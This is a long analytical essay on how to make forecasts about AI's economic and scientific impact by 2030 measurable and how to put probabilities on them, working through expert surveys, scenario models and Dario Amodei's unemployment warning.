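The published wording was right only for someone like the third panelist, who expects a unanimous and correct vote. She is sure the result will be either 0% or 100%. The institute scores such estimates by squared error, so her best answer is 23%, the average of the two results weighted by how likely she thinks each is. But she might instead have answered 0%, the result she thinks more likely.

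Readers pointed out the mistake, and by early December 2025 the institute had corrected its paper. In the corrected version, the average expert predicts that 23% of panelists will say the rapid scenario fits best. This describes the question accurately, but we still can't tell what the panelists meant by their answers. At least one superforecaster later said he had misread the question, and the people who wrote it had confused the two meanings in their paper. The 23% is therefore unreliable as a probability of rapid progress.

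The researchers had good reasons to ask about a vote. They can count votes in 2030 and reward accurate predictions, whereas people may still disagree about which scenario came true. Even a panelist who would call any future "rapid" can predict what colleagues will say. But the researchers could also have asked panelists for their own probability. With both answers, a reader could distinguish a belief about AI from a belief about the panel. The later question about AGI avoids part of the problem, because panelists gave a real probability, although it was the probability that a majority would agree and not that AGI would exist.

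Anyone predicting a vote also needs to know who will vote. The researchers told panelists that 40% of the panel were computer scientists and 10% were economists, but the counts in their paper give 22% and 20%. The institute has planned LEAP's surveys only through 2028, so it may have to recruit a different panel for the 2030 vote. Voters will have no "none of these" option, so a world with less progress than the slow scenario would still count as "slow".

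### Scoring people against other forecasters

Some questions can never be checked, such as whether a tax passed in 2027 prevented job losses. Murphy and colleagues list reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and others proposed in 2021, as one possible way to reward good answers to such questions. An organizer divides skilled forecasters into two groups that cannot confer. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast and loses points according to the squared error. If the other group is skilled and has the same evidence, the best guess at its median is also the best guess at the truth, so careful forecasting should improve a person's score.

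This reasoning fails for a forecaster who knows something the others don't. Suppose an engineer has seen an unreleased system and thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will make a major discovery by 2028, but she expects the other group's median to be 25%. If she is right about the median, her penalty is 0.35², or about 0.12, for answering 60% and zero for answering 25%. If she were scored on the outcome and the discovery happened, her penalty would be 0.16 for answering 60% and 0.56 for answering 25%. Reciprocal scoring therefore gives her a reason to leave her best evidence out of her forecast. Two groups that share the same mistake can also get perfect scores under this method.

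LEAP already loses some inside knowledge because several panelists skip questions they have inside knowledge about. Another method, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, rewards answers that prove more common than the group predicted. This gives people less reason to copy the expected majority, but it still compares opinions only with each other. The institute says it will probably use a score of this general kind when panelists estimate a missing value on the resolution date. Pressure toward consensus could then affect the official answer as well as the forecasts.

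### A scale of past technologies

People can judge claims about overall upheaval by comparing AI with earlier inventions. The statistician Nate Silver proposed a Technological Richter Scale in his book *On the Edge*. Like the earthquake scale, it is roughly logarithmic, so each level represents several times the impact of the one below. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists how likely AI was to be at each level by 2040.

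| Level | Description | Examples | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 7 | Technology of the month, year or decade | A leading brand of windshield wipers; the VCR; credit cards | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity, automobiles | 35% | 34% |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Agriculture, the wheel | 24% | 23% |
| 10 | Event that alters the fate of the planet | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

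These answers are about 2040, so they can't directly support or contradict a forecast for 2030. They are more useful for showing how opinions change. Among experts who answered both times, the share who thought level 8 was most likely rose from 38% in mid-2025 to 53% in spring 2026.

A report should give the probability of each level, because the average level is less informative. Suppose one forecaster is certain of level 8 and another sees equal chances of levels 6 and 10. Both forecasts average 8, but if each level meant ten times the impact of the one below, the second forecaster would expect about 50 times as much impact as the first.

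The institute does not plan to resolve the question, which it calls inherently subjective, and instead offered prizes for thoughtful reasoning. A panel could still rate AI on the scale in December 2030, but the organizers would first need to reword the question. It asks about "net impact", so if two panelists both thought that AI's large benefits and large harms canceled out, one might choose a low level and the other a high one. It would be clearer to ask how much AI has changed society, for better or worse.

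The other problem is that people judge electricity by more than a century of effects, whereas ChatGPT will be only eight years old at the end of 2030. Comparing technologies at the same age is fairer. For instance, organizers could ask whether at least 60 of 100 historians of technology will say that AI has changed daily life more than smartphones had by mid-2015, eight years after the iPhone came out. Faggella's prediction could fail that test, although he might reply that he did not mean changes to daily life.

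### A bundle of narrower questions

A forecaster can also divide a broad claim into measurable parts. "AI will transform science by 2030" might become questions about published papers, new drugs and unsolved mathematical problems. This works well when people disagree about what the broad claim means, because each can look at the parts they care about.

Every part has to be able to change before the deadline. LEAP's panelists forecast what share of sales of newly approved American drugs will come from AI-discovered ones. But Murphy and colleagues cite an industry analysis in which successful drugs took an average of 10.5 years to go from the first human trials to approval. AI could discover an excellent drug in 2027 without affecting sales in 2030, so the number of AI-discovered drugs in mid-stage trials would be a better measure.

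Some parts may also measure activity instead of discovery. LEAP's question about scientific papers uses keywords in abstracts to identify those that engage with AI, so it would count a paper that criticizes AI but might miss one whose proof was found with AI. Unsolved problems test discovery more directly. Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* describes FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark of meaningful research problems that mathematicians have not solved. The question writer must decide whether partial solutions count. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that AI appears to have solved as many as eight of the ten problems in the First Proof test "at least partially", so a count of complete solutions could be lower.

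The writer also has to decide in advance how many parts must come true. If the rule is at least three out of five, and each part has a 30% chance, the broad claim has about a 16% chance when the parts are independent. If all five depend on one cause, such as a much better model, and so come true or fail together, the chance is 30%. The five separate probabilities therefore aren't enough to determine how likely the broad claim is.

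### OpenAI's forecast of discoveries

One prediction on jessicata's list comes from OpenAI, which expected AI in 2026 "to be capable of making very small discoveries" and was "pretty confident" that in 2028 and beyond it would have systems capable of more significant ones. The first half covers AI in general, so another company's system could fulfill it, but the second half covers only OpenAI's own systems. Neither half defines a significant discovery or how much help people may give. "2028 and beyond" also has no end date, so a fair grader might use 31 December 2028 and record that choice as an interpretation.

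On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Such a check is strong evidence that a proof is correct, but it doesn't show that the theorem is new or interesting. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

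This evidence and the Erdős result probably satisfy the forecast for 2026. A single new and correct theorem should be enough to meet the "very small" standard. A judge who also requires that specialists care about the result can cite the Erdős problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades.

The forecast for 2028 is harder to judge, because two fair judges could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether it has come true. According to The Next Web, the manuscripts include a proof of the Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, for a special class of geometric objects called CM abelian varieties. If the proof is correct, one judge could call it significant because it settles a long-standing case of a famous problem, and the forecast would have come true two years early. The other judge could first ask whether the proof contains a new idea. Bain Capital Ventures'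 *'Begin Proof' with Daniel Litt* reports that Litt distinguishes progress on neglected technical questions, where a machine's persistence helps, from genuine conceptual breakthroughs. If the model had mainly combined known techniques, this judge would not call the proof significant.

Judges can also disagree about who deserves the credit. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* then reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. One judge might count the discovery if Claude took a step that the group had not. Another might refuse to count it because the group was probably close to finding the system without Claude.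 The enzyme system is therefore much weaker evidence for OpenAI's 2026 forecast than the Erdős problem, which the AI reportedly solved on its own.

Each of the four methods would turn the 2028 forecast into a different question:

| Method | Question for 31 December 2028 |
|---|---|
| Named judge | Does Litt say that an OpenAI system has made a significant mathematical discovery? |
| Panel | Do at least five of nine specialists, chosen in advance, say so? |
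| Scale | Do most of the panel rank its best result above a list of results published in 2025? |
| Bundle | Has an OpenAI system fully solved at least three problems from a fixed list of open ones? |

The panel is the best choice for the main question because significance is a matter of expert opinion, and a single judge's taste could otherwise decide the answer. The specialists should vote separately on whether the result is correct, whether it is new, whether it is important and whether the AI supplied the main idea. Separate votes would show readers, for example, that all nine specialists accept a proof as correct but split five to four on its importance.

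## Putting a probability on large effects by 2030

At the end of 2026, Amodei's warning has almost three and a half years left. Planning around it requires a probability, but he said only that it "could" happen. Forecasters can estimate one by counting how often similar things have happened, splitting the future into scenarios, building an economic model or asking experts. Each method has different weaknesses, so it helps to apply several to the same claim.

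### Counting past episodes

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has monthly unemployment figures from January 1948 onward. In those 79 years the rate reached 10% in three episodes: ten months in 1982–83, one month in 2009 and four months in 2020. That makes 0.038 episodes a year. If episodes arrive at random at a constant rate, the chance of at least one within T years is

P = 1 − e^(−0.038 × T).

This gives a 12.4% chance that unemployment will reach 10% in at least one month during the three and a half years to May 2030, which is the lenient version of the question. (Multiplying 0.038 by 3.5 gives 13.3%, which is slightly too high because it counts a period with two episodes twice.) The six-month average has gone above 10% in only two episodes, so the same formula gives an 8.5% chance that it will do so in this period.

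Three episodes are too few to estimate the rate precisely. It could plausibly be as low as one a century or as high as one a decade, which would mean a 3% or 30% chance by May 2030. A base rate is useful because it is hard to skew much to suit an argument, and it gives later adjustments a starting point.

The most obvious adjustment is for the low starting point. Unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, so it would have to rise by 5.8 points to reach 10%. Since 1948 it has risen that far within three and a half years only once, in 2020. It rose 5.6 points before October 2009 and 5.2 points before the peak of late 1982. Counting only 2020 cuts the estimate to about 4%, while also counting 2009, because it came so close, gives 8.5%. But a low rate does little to rule out a large rise, since unemployment was 4.4% in the spring of 2007 and 3.5% in February 2020, shortly before two of the three episodes.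 A reasonable estimate after this adjustment is about 8%.

AI caused none of those episodes, so the 8% covers financial crises, pandemics and other familiar shocks. AI adds a risk of its own. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them pushes unemployment to 10% is

P = 1 − (1 − P_other) × (1 − P_AI).

If the risks were independent, an 8% chance from other causes and, say, a 5% chance from AI would give a total of 12.6%. They are not quite independent, because firms may automate faster in a recession. AI could also cause a recession if it disappointed investors and data center construction collapsed. Unemployment would then rise because AI had done too little, nearly the opposite of what Amodei predicted.

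Past frequencies are of little help in estimating the probability of an event that has never happened. US economic growth has not exceeded 15% in any year since 1948, but the probability that it will is not zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula, gives an event that has not occurred in n years a k/(n + k + 1) chance of occurring in the next k years. With 77 years of annual growth figures and the four years from 2027 to 2030, that is about 5%. But the formula gives the same 5% for growth above 9%, 15% or 90%, since none of them has occurred. To assign them different probabilities, a forecaster needs some account of how AI would change the economy.

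### Splitting the forecast by scenario

Many people find it easier to say what unemployment would be if AI improved very fast than to forecast it outright. The formula that splits a forecast by whether capable AI arrives also works for three or more scenarios, provided that they cover every possibility without overlapping:

overall forecast = sum of (probability of scenario × forecast within scenario).

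The formula is exact for probabilities and averages and approximate for medians.

Karger and colleagues collected the numbers for such a calculation between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 people working in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts they invited completed it. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted their answers by experience and region. This changed the forecasts for 2030 only modestly.

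The three scenarios describe what AI will be able to do at the end of 2030. The economic figures below are the economists' median forecasts.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | AI does about half of those that take an experienced person eight hours | AI does almost all that take up to five days | No human freelancer outperforms AI |
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's, few original solutions | Rapid improvements in fields such as solar cells, with human assistants | Years of work done in days, weeks or months |
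| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly | Do it in any US home as fast as most people | Do it anywhere in the world and fix the plumbing |
| Economists' average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Yearly GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Unemployment, start of 2030 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

The economists thus gave moderate or rapid progress a combined probability of 61.4%. For growth, the formula gives

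0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.47.

Asked for a single forecast without a scenario, the median economist said 2.5%, so the answers are consistent. That is higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts Karger and colleagues looked at, most of which are close to 2%. It is still an ordinary rate for the United States. The same calculation for unemployment gives 5.1%, compared with a single forecast of 5.0%.

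Each economist's 90th percentile, the unemployment rate they gave a one-in-ten chance of being exceeded, indicates how likely they thought 10% unemployment was, which the median of 5% does not. The median economist put this rate at 7.8%. About three-quarters put it at 9.8% or lower, so they considered 10% unemployment less than 10% likely. The AI experts were more divided, with a median of 8.3% but a quarter of them at 10.5% or higher. US unemployment has been above 7.8% in roughly one month in ten since 1948, so the typical economist's one-in-ten outcome looks much like the historical record, with little visible allowance for AI.

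These answers can't be used directly for the question about Amodei, because the researchers asked for the unemployment rate at the beginning of 2030, while his claim could come true in any month up to May 2030. Unemployment has been at 10% or more in only 15 of the roughly 950 months since 1948, or 1.6%, but the chance of reaching that level at some point in three and a half years is about 12%. A jump in 2028 that had faded by 2030 would satisfy the lenient question but would not change the answer to the survey's.

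The economists' other answers for 2030 also differ from his warning about junior office jobs. They expected unemployment among 20- to 24-year-olds to be 9.5%, or 11% with rapid progress. They expected the share of the labor force in business and analytical jobs to rise from 20.4% to 21%, though they expected clerical jobs to shrink.

The survey's more dramatic results are for 2050. They include a fall in labor-force participation to 55%, while the median economist expected 59.3% at the start of 2030 even with rapid progress. The AI experts' corresponding forecast for growth was 3.7% a year in the late 2020s and 5.3% in the late 2040s. The survey's 2050 figures shouldn't be compared directly with Amodei's five-year forecast because they cover different periods.

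### How slow is the slow scenario?

Even the slow scenario is quite demanding. By the end of 2030 AI must be able to plan and book a week's family vacation as well as a discerning travel agent, resolve most customer complaints and produce a three-minute song that listeners rate as highly as a major label's. It must do all this reliably and at no more than the cost of a human professional. A respondent who expected AI to stall in 2026 could only choose "slow". The finding that most experts expect at least moderate progress is still informative, but the 38.6% for the slow scenario combines the probability that AI improves slowly with the probability that it hardly improves at all.

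The missing scenario matters for unemployment because a stall could bring down the AI investment boom. Respondents who worked on AI policy mentioned that danger more often than the other groups did. Anyone using the "slow" forecast has to average over a quiet few years and a possible crash, and an average of 5% doesn't show how high unemployment would be in either case.

In the design's defense, its instructions were fairly careful. Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios covered what AI could do, not how widely people would use it. The researchers acknowledged that reasonable people could disagree about what counts as slow, and that AI might advance quickly in one area and slowly in another, so they asked respondents to judge which scenario fit best overall. Most of those whose written reasoning departed from the descriptions expected faster progress in mental work and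 slower progress in robotics. At the end of 2026, that combination also seems likelier. It is awkward for a design that asks for one overall scenario, because office jobs depend on progress in mental work and dishwashers depend on progress in robotics.

Other parts of the instructions may have pulled the answers toward familiar numbers. The researchers asked for the probability that each scenario would be a future panel's most common choice, but they showed respondents the average vote shares from LEAP's earlier question (30% slow, 48% moderate and 22% rapid), which are not probabilities. The survey page also displayed past data beside each economic question, and the researchers accept that this may have anchored people to history.

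LEAP gave 231 experts an abridged version of the survey in February 2026. Their median probability for rapid progress was 20%, twice that of the experts in the original sample. The difference may reflect the later date or the different mix of people. Among economists alone, the probability also doubled, but the median growth forecast stayed at 2.5%.

### What the experts disagree about

That last result fits the survey's main finding about disagreement. Karger and colleagues found that people's economic forecasts differ mostly for reasons other than how much AI progress they expect. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that expected AI progress was the main reason.

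This result comes from dividing up the variance, a measure of how spread out the forecasts are. It covers growth rates drawn by picking an economist at random, then a scenario according to the probabilities, then a growth rate from that economist's forecast for that scenario. For growth up to 2030, 79% of the variance came from each economist's own uncertainty about what would happen within a scenario. Another 16% came from economists disagreeing about growth within the same scenario. Individual economists' uncertainty about which scenario would occur accounted for about 5%, and disagreement between economists about which scenario was likely accounted for 0.3%. The figures for unemployment are very similar.

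The small effect that economists expected from rapid AI progress helps explain the 0.3%. They disagreed about how likely rapid progress was, with a quarter giving it a probability below 7% and a quarter giving it 20% or more. But the median economist thought it would raise growth by only about one percentage point, so moving from 7% to 20% changes the overall growth forecast by about 0.1 points. For someone who thinks rapid progress means growth of 15%, the same change in probability would move the forecast by 1.7 points. Disagreement about the pace of AI therefore matters little among people who agree that the pace has modest effects by 2030, but it would matter a great deal in a group that included more people like Amodei. Karger and colleagues say that their sample may not capture the most extreme beliefs in the industry.

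Most readers would do well to spend at least as much effort on the forecast within each scenario as on the scenarios' probabilities. News about a more capable model changes those probabilities but leaves open how fast firms will adopt the model and where the people they dismiss will go.

### Building a model

To build a model, a forecaster has to write down those missing steps. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) built a model covering 2026 to 2030 for Anthropic's research institute. They treat the economy as a collection of tasks, such as reviewing a contract, and count each performance of a task separately, since AI reviews some contracts but not others.

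A user of the model starts by choosing how many tasks AI affects, how widely people use it for them, how much it raises productivity on each, how often it replaces the worker instead of helping, and how many new tasks it creates for people. In an invented example, AI can do half of all mental work, people use it for 30% of that half, and it cuts costs by 30% wherever they use it. If mental work makes up 40% of all costs, the economy saves 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 1.8% of its costs. Multiplying these fractions can give a small effect even when AI is very capable. Doubling the use of AI would double the saving, even if the technology didn't improve.

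The model then assigns each piece of work to whichever is cheaper, a person or a machine, and combines the results into total output. Korinek and colleagues assume that tasks depend on one another, so that plenty of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of another. In their formula, with the value they choose for this dependence, output Y follows from

1/Y = sum of (w² / y),

where y is the amount of each piece of work and w is its share of spending at the start. If there are two equally important tasks and AI makes one of them unlimited, while the amount of the other stays the same, output only doubles. The work that AI cannot do becomes the bottleneck.

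The calculation divides workers into two groups: knowledge workers, broadly defined to include managers, professionals, sales staff and office staff, and everyone else. AI directly lowers the demand for knowledge workers. The more slowly their pay falls in response, the more jobs firms cut. People who lose those jobs look for work mostly in the other group, and changing occupations takes time because a software engineer can't easily become an electrician. Unemployment depends on how many people have to move and how long it takes them.

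In the model, AI also speeds up research, but this raises productivity by less than 1% by 2030 because research still needs physical work. Korinek and colleagues leave out some of the ways AI could speed up its own development, and they say this part of their estimate is probably too low.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* presents the results for a general audience. Together, the two publications give these figures for 2030:

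| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of AI | An economic impact like the internet's | Can do half of knowledge work, though people still do most tasks without it | Better than people at the vast majority of knowledge tasks; does almost half of today's knowledge work |
| GDP compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
| Economic growth | Less than half a point above normal | Twice the normal rate | About 15% a year |
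| Workers' share of income (60% now) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 0.1 points higher | Within the historical range | About 12% |

Korinek and colleagues say that their three scenarios are not predictions and that "we attach no probabilities" to them. The number and order of the scenarios are therefore no evidence that each has a one-third chance or that the middle one is the likeliest. The researchers also surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI's future abilities and use, and about 10% gave answers in line with the extreme scenario. That figure is the share of respondents whose beliefs, if correct, would lead to the extreme scenario, not the probability that it will happen.

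The model is most useful for finding out what Amodei's range of 10% to 20% unemployment would require. Only the extreme scenario reaches that range, with unemployment at 12% and nearly one in five knowledge workers without a job. In that scenario, AI does nearly all the knowledge tasks it performs without human help and creates essentially no new ones for people. Employers adopt it quickly, and the workers they displace are slow to find other occupations. Anthropic says the scenario would probably also require AI that improves itself. If any of these conditions fails badly, the result moves toward the substantial scenario, in which knowledge jobs shrink by about 4%.

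Unemployment could still be worse than the model shows, because Korinek and colleagues leave out ordinary recessions, financial crises, advanced robots, and the further job losses when displaced workers spend less. But some of the outside economists who read a draft doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all, and some thought the extreme scenario was better described as a thought experiment. Anthropic published these criticisms with the results.

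This scenario implies much faster growth than the economists forecast. An economy 32% larger after four years has grown about 7 percentage points a year faster than it otherwise would have. In the survey, the AI experts gave a one-in-ten chance that total growth would exceed 6.5% a year with rapid progress. The respondents considered similar AI abilities but expected firms, workers and power grids to adapt much more slowly.

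Nearly all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so a calm labor market at the end of 2026 is only weak evidence against the extreme scenario.

### Using a panel's estimates

LEAP gives some of the most specific numbers for effects smaller than mass unemployment. It forecast that in 2030 AI would account for 7% of US electricity and 18% of work hours, and its median expert expected 15% of American adults to use AI for companionship every day. Companionship use on that scale would be a large change in daily life, but it would not show up in economic statistics.

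These are estimates of a quantity, and turning them into probabilities takes care. If the median expert says 18%, about half of the panel thinks the true figure is more likely than not to be at least 18%. That gives a probability of roughly 50% for the 18% cut-off, but little information about any other. Estimating the chance that the figure reaches 30% requires the experts' upper percentiles, as with unemployment.

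Comparing a second panel can show how much a forecast depends on who is asked. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave median forecasts of 4% for AI's share of electricity and 10% for its share of work hours in 2030. Under rapid AI progress, the fastest scenario, they expected 7.4% and 24%. LEAP's ordinary forecast for electricity is therefore close to the economists' forecast for that scenario.

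Extending the existing trend is a useful check on both forecasts. The assisted share of work hours rose from 4.1% in September 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. At the end of 2030 it will be about 12% if it keeps adding the same number of points each year, or about 20% if it keeps growing by the same percentage. The economists' forecast is slightly below the first path and LEAP's is slightly below the second, so the two panels may disagree mainly about whether growth will be linear or exponential. New technologies often spread quickly and then level off, so extending the percentage path over four years is risky.

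### Ranges that are too narrow

The percentiles in these surveys are useful only if people give wide enough ranges, and often they don't. In late 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini invited readers of his website to answer 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, on topics such as the value of AI companies and how AI would rank in programming contests. For each quantity he asked for a 90% confidence interval, a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer.

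Carlini could find overconfidence before any of the answers were known. In *AI forecasting retrospective* (2025), he reports that on the programming question, no possible result fell inside more than half of the readers' ranges. At least half of them were therefore certain to be wrong, though each had claimed to be 90% sure. They could have given wider ranges, and anyone with no idea could have answered 0 to 100. Carlini saw the same overconfidence across all the questions, both in people who expected AI to take everyone's job and in people who expected it to be useless.

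One question alone would be weak evidence of poor calibration, because well-calibrated people can all be wrong when something surprises them, such as a sudden jump in AI's abilities, and make up for it on other questions. A pattern across 30 questions is harder to explain this way. His readers chose to take part and had no money at stake, so they may have been less careful than paid forecasters who spent eight hours on a survey.

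Correcting a forecast for overconfidence changes the probability of extreme outcomes more than it changes the middle estimate. The median economist's 10th and 90th percentiles for unemployment were 3.0% and 7.8%, a range that should contain the true figure 80% of the time. If such ranges contain it only 60% of the time, and the misses fall equally on both sides, the chance of unemployment above 7.8% is 20% instead of 10%. People who are sure that upheaval is coming may also be overconfident, and Faggella's near certainty leaves even less room for error than the economists' ranges do.

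Pooling many people's forecasts can also widen the range. For their main results, Karger and colleagues took the median of each percentile, which gives growth of 1.0% to 4.0% a year up to 2030. When they instead pooled all the economists' forecasts into a single distribution, the range became 0.7% to 4.6%, because it included the economists' disagreements. The researchers prefer the medians for accuracy, citing evidence that pooling can make good forecasts too wide.

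### A number for Amodei's warning

Splitting the forecast into scenarios gives a rough estimate of the risk from AI itself. The scenario probabilities in this table come from the economists, and the chances of a large effect within each scenario are judgments that readers can replace with their own.

| Scenario | Probability | Chance that AI pushes unemployment to 10% by May 2030 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
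| Slow | 38.6% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2% | 0.9% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 20% | 2.8% |
| Total | | | 3.9% |

The 20% estimate starts from the economists' forecasts. Assuming rapid progress, their median forecast for unemployment was 6%, and their pooled forecasts had a standard deviation of 3 points. A bell curve with those values gives about a 9% chance that unemployment is 10% or more. Doubling that to roughly 20% allows for overconfidence and for a rise that peaks before or after the survey date. The survey's rapid scenario describes only what AI can do, so a much higher estimate would need a reason to expect fast adoption and workers who are slow to change jobs, as in Anthropic's extreme scenario.

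Combining this 4% with the 8% for other causes, treating the two risks as independent, gives about a 12% chance of at least one month of 10% unemployment by May 2030. This happens to match the simple base rate used as the starting point. The chance that Amodei will be right for the reason he gave is only 4%.

More worried readers can change two of the assumptions. Raising the probability of rapid progress to 23%, the median among LEAP's AI experts in February 2026, and lowering that of slow progress by the same amount increases the risk from AI to about 6%. Keeping the economists' probabilities but raising the 20% in the table to 50% increases it to 8%. Making both changes increases it to about 13% and raises the chance of 10% unemployment from any cause to 20%. All these totals are compatible with Assadi's "below 30%", which he gave for a longer period and a stricter rule.

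The other half of the warning, about entry-level jobs, has no long historical record from which to estimate a probability. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found an 11% fall in young workers' employment in exposed jobs, which is roughly 3% a year. At that pace, employment would be about 15% lower in May 2030 than when Amodei spoke. To be 50% lower by then, it would have to fall by about 15% a year from mid-2026, five times as fast. A fall that fast could happen in a world like the extreme scenario but is hard to imagine in the others. A reader who gives such a world a 5% chance, and thinks the jobs would have an 80% chance of halving in it and a 2% chance otherwise, would put the probability of this part of the warning coming true at about 6%.

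## Grading a claim before and after its deadline

Commentators have already begun to grade Amodei's warning. Late in 2026, Garicano wrote of the predicted job apocalypse that "there are no signs of it yet", which fairly describes the unemployment rate. But the claim beneath his headline that reports of it "have been greatly exaggerated" is a verdict on the warning, made three and a half years before its deadline.

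### Reporting a claim that is still open

An open claim is neither right nor wrong yet. Calling Amodei's warning "wrong so far" or "on track" assumes that the effect should build up steadily, which he never said. A status report can instead give the latest figure, the cut-off, the time left and a current probability.

| December 2026 | Unemployment | Entry-level office jobs |
|---|---|---|
| State | Open | Open |
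| Window | May 2026 to May 2030 | The same |
| Latest figure | 4.0% in November 2026 | In exposed jobs, 11% fewer workers aged 22 to 25 in June 2026 than in November 2022 |
| Cut-off | 10% | Half of the jobs gone, counting from May 2025 |
| Rough probability | 12% from any cause, 4% because of AI | 6% |

The unemployment rate fell to 4% in November, from 4.1% in October and 4.5% a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026), so it has moved away from Amodei's range. But dpa-AFX's *U.S. Employment Unexpectedly Dips By 6,000 Jobs In November* (2026) reports that the labor force shrank by 178,000 people while the number in work rose by only 22,000. If those 178,000 people had kept looking for jobs, the rate would still be about 4.1%.

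Monthly job counts are an even less reliable basis for a status report. The government first reported that employers added 29,000 jobs in September 2026. A month later it raised the figure to 60,000 (IndustryWeek, *October Jobs Report*, 2026), and the month after that it cut it to 3,000. Anyone who had called the warning weaker in November because of strong hiring would have had to retract that judgment in December.

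The warning's claims about unemployment and junior jobs also need separate reports, because the evidence differs for each. The Straits Times says that first-time claims for unemployment benefits have fallen to their lowest in more than 57 years, but that young Americans "have virtually been locked out" of the labor market. Employers are keeping the staff they have and hiring few beginners, which counts against the unemployment claim and is somewhat more favorable to the one about junior jobs.

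### How fast unemployment would have to rise

From 4.1% in October 2026, unemployment would have to rise by 5.9 points in 43 months, or about 0.14 points a month, to reach 10% by May 2030. Starting from November's 4.0% gives the same monthly rate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Recession of 2007–2009* (2012) reports unemployment of 5.0% in December 2007 and 10.0% in October 2009. That rise took 22 months, at about 0.23 points a month.

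Speed is therefore no obstacle. At the pace of 2007–09, unemployment could stay at 4.0% until March 2028 and still reach 10% in time.

The size of the rise is the harder part. Starting from 4.0%, a rise of five points, as in 2007–09, would take the rate only to 9%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2010) gives increases of 4.2 points for the recession of 1974–75 and 3.6 points for that of 1981–82. From the same starting point, those increases would take the rate to 8.2% and 7.6%.

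Unemployment usually stays flat for years and then jumps, so checking each month whether it is keeping up with an average rise of 0.14 points a month can be misleading. It is more useful to calculate how the required pace changes if the rate stays flat.

| If unemployment is still 4.0% in | Months left | Points a month needed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 42 | 0.14 |
| November 2027 | 30 | 0.20 |
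| November 2028 | 18 | 0.33 |
| November 2029 | 6 | 1.00 |

Some time in 2028, the required pace of increase in unemployment will exceed that of 2007–09. After that, only a shock like the pandemic, which added about ten points in a single month, would be fast enough. The probability should also fall as the deadline approaches. If the risk is spread evenly over the period, a 12% chance with 42 months left shrinks to about 5% with 18 months left. The risk from AI should shrink more slowly, because most people who expect AI to cause mass unemployment expect it towards the end of the decade.

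Anton Korinek, who led the scenario work for Anthropic, thinks other evidence will arrive sooner. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, he says the next year or two will show how rapidly AI's abilities grow, how rapidly it spreads through the economy and how much it raises productivity. These are better early signals than unemployment. In Anthropic's middle scenario, AI does 12% of the economy's tasks by 2030, compared with a third of that share in the modest scenario and nearly a third of all tasks in the extreme one. Unemployment in the middle scenario is still only 4.6%. A forecaster who sees AI's share of tasks rise rapidly should therefore revise their estimate well before the unemployment rate changes.

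Other shocks could obscure AI's effect on unemployment, as Axios also reports. By December 2026, investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates, the United States was at war with Iran, and retirements and the crackdown on immigration were shrinking the workforce. Higher interest rates and the war could raise unemployment in 2027 and make the extreme scenario appear to have begun, while the shrinking workforce could keep unemployment low even if AI were destroying jobs. A forecaster who writes down now which figures would change her estimate, and by how much, will find it harder to treat every shock as confirmation.

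### "Writing 90 percent of the code"

Another of Amodei's forecasts has passed its deadline. At a Council on Foreign Relations event on 10 March 2025, the think tank's president asked him about AI's effect on employment. In his answer, transcribed in the Council's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said AI was progressing fastest in programming. He thought that "in three to six months" AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. He said programmers would still have to decide what to build and whether the design was secure.

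The first forecast expired on 10 September 2025 and the second on 10 March 2026. Both specify an amount and a date, but he didn't say whose code he meant, so reporters supplied their own scope. Three days after he made the forecasts, Fortune (2025) wrote that AI would be writing "90% of all the code produced", while Business Insider wrote "all of the code in our software".

If he meant all the code in the world, he was almost certainly wrong, although direct evidence is thin. When the six months were over, The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, to grade the forecast. Claude gave it an F and estimated from industry surveys that AI wrote about 40% of all code, and 20% to 25% of the code that went into production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but the true share would have to be about twice the estimate for the forecast to be right. The founder of a start-up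 told the same reporters he wouldn't be surprised if AI wrote or first drafted 90% of front-end code, which produces the part of a website that users see. His figure covers only that kind of code and includes first drafts that people may have finished.

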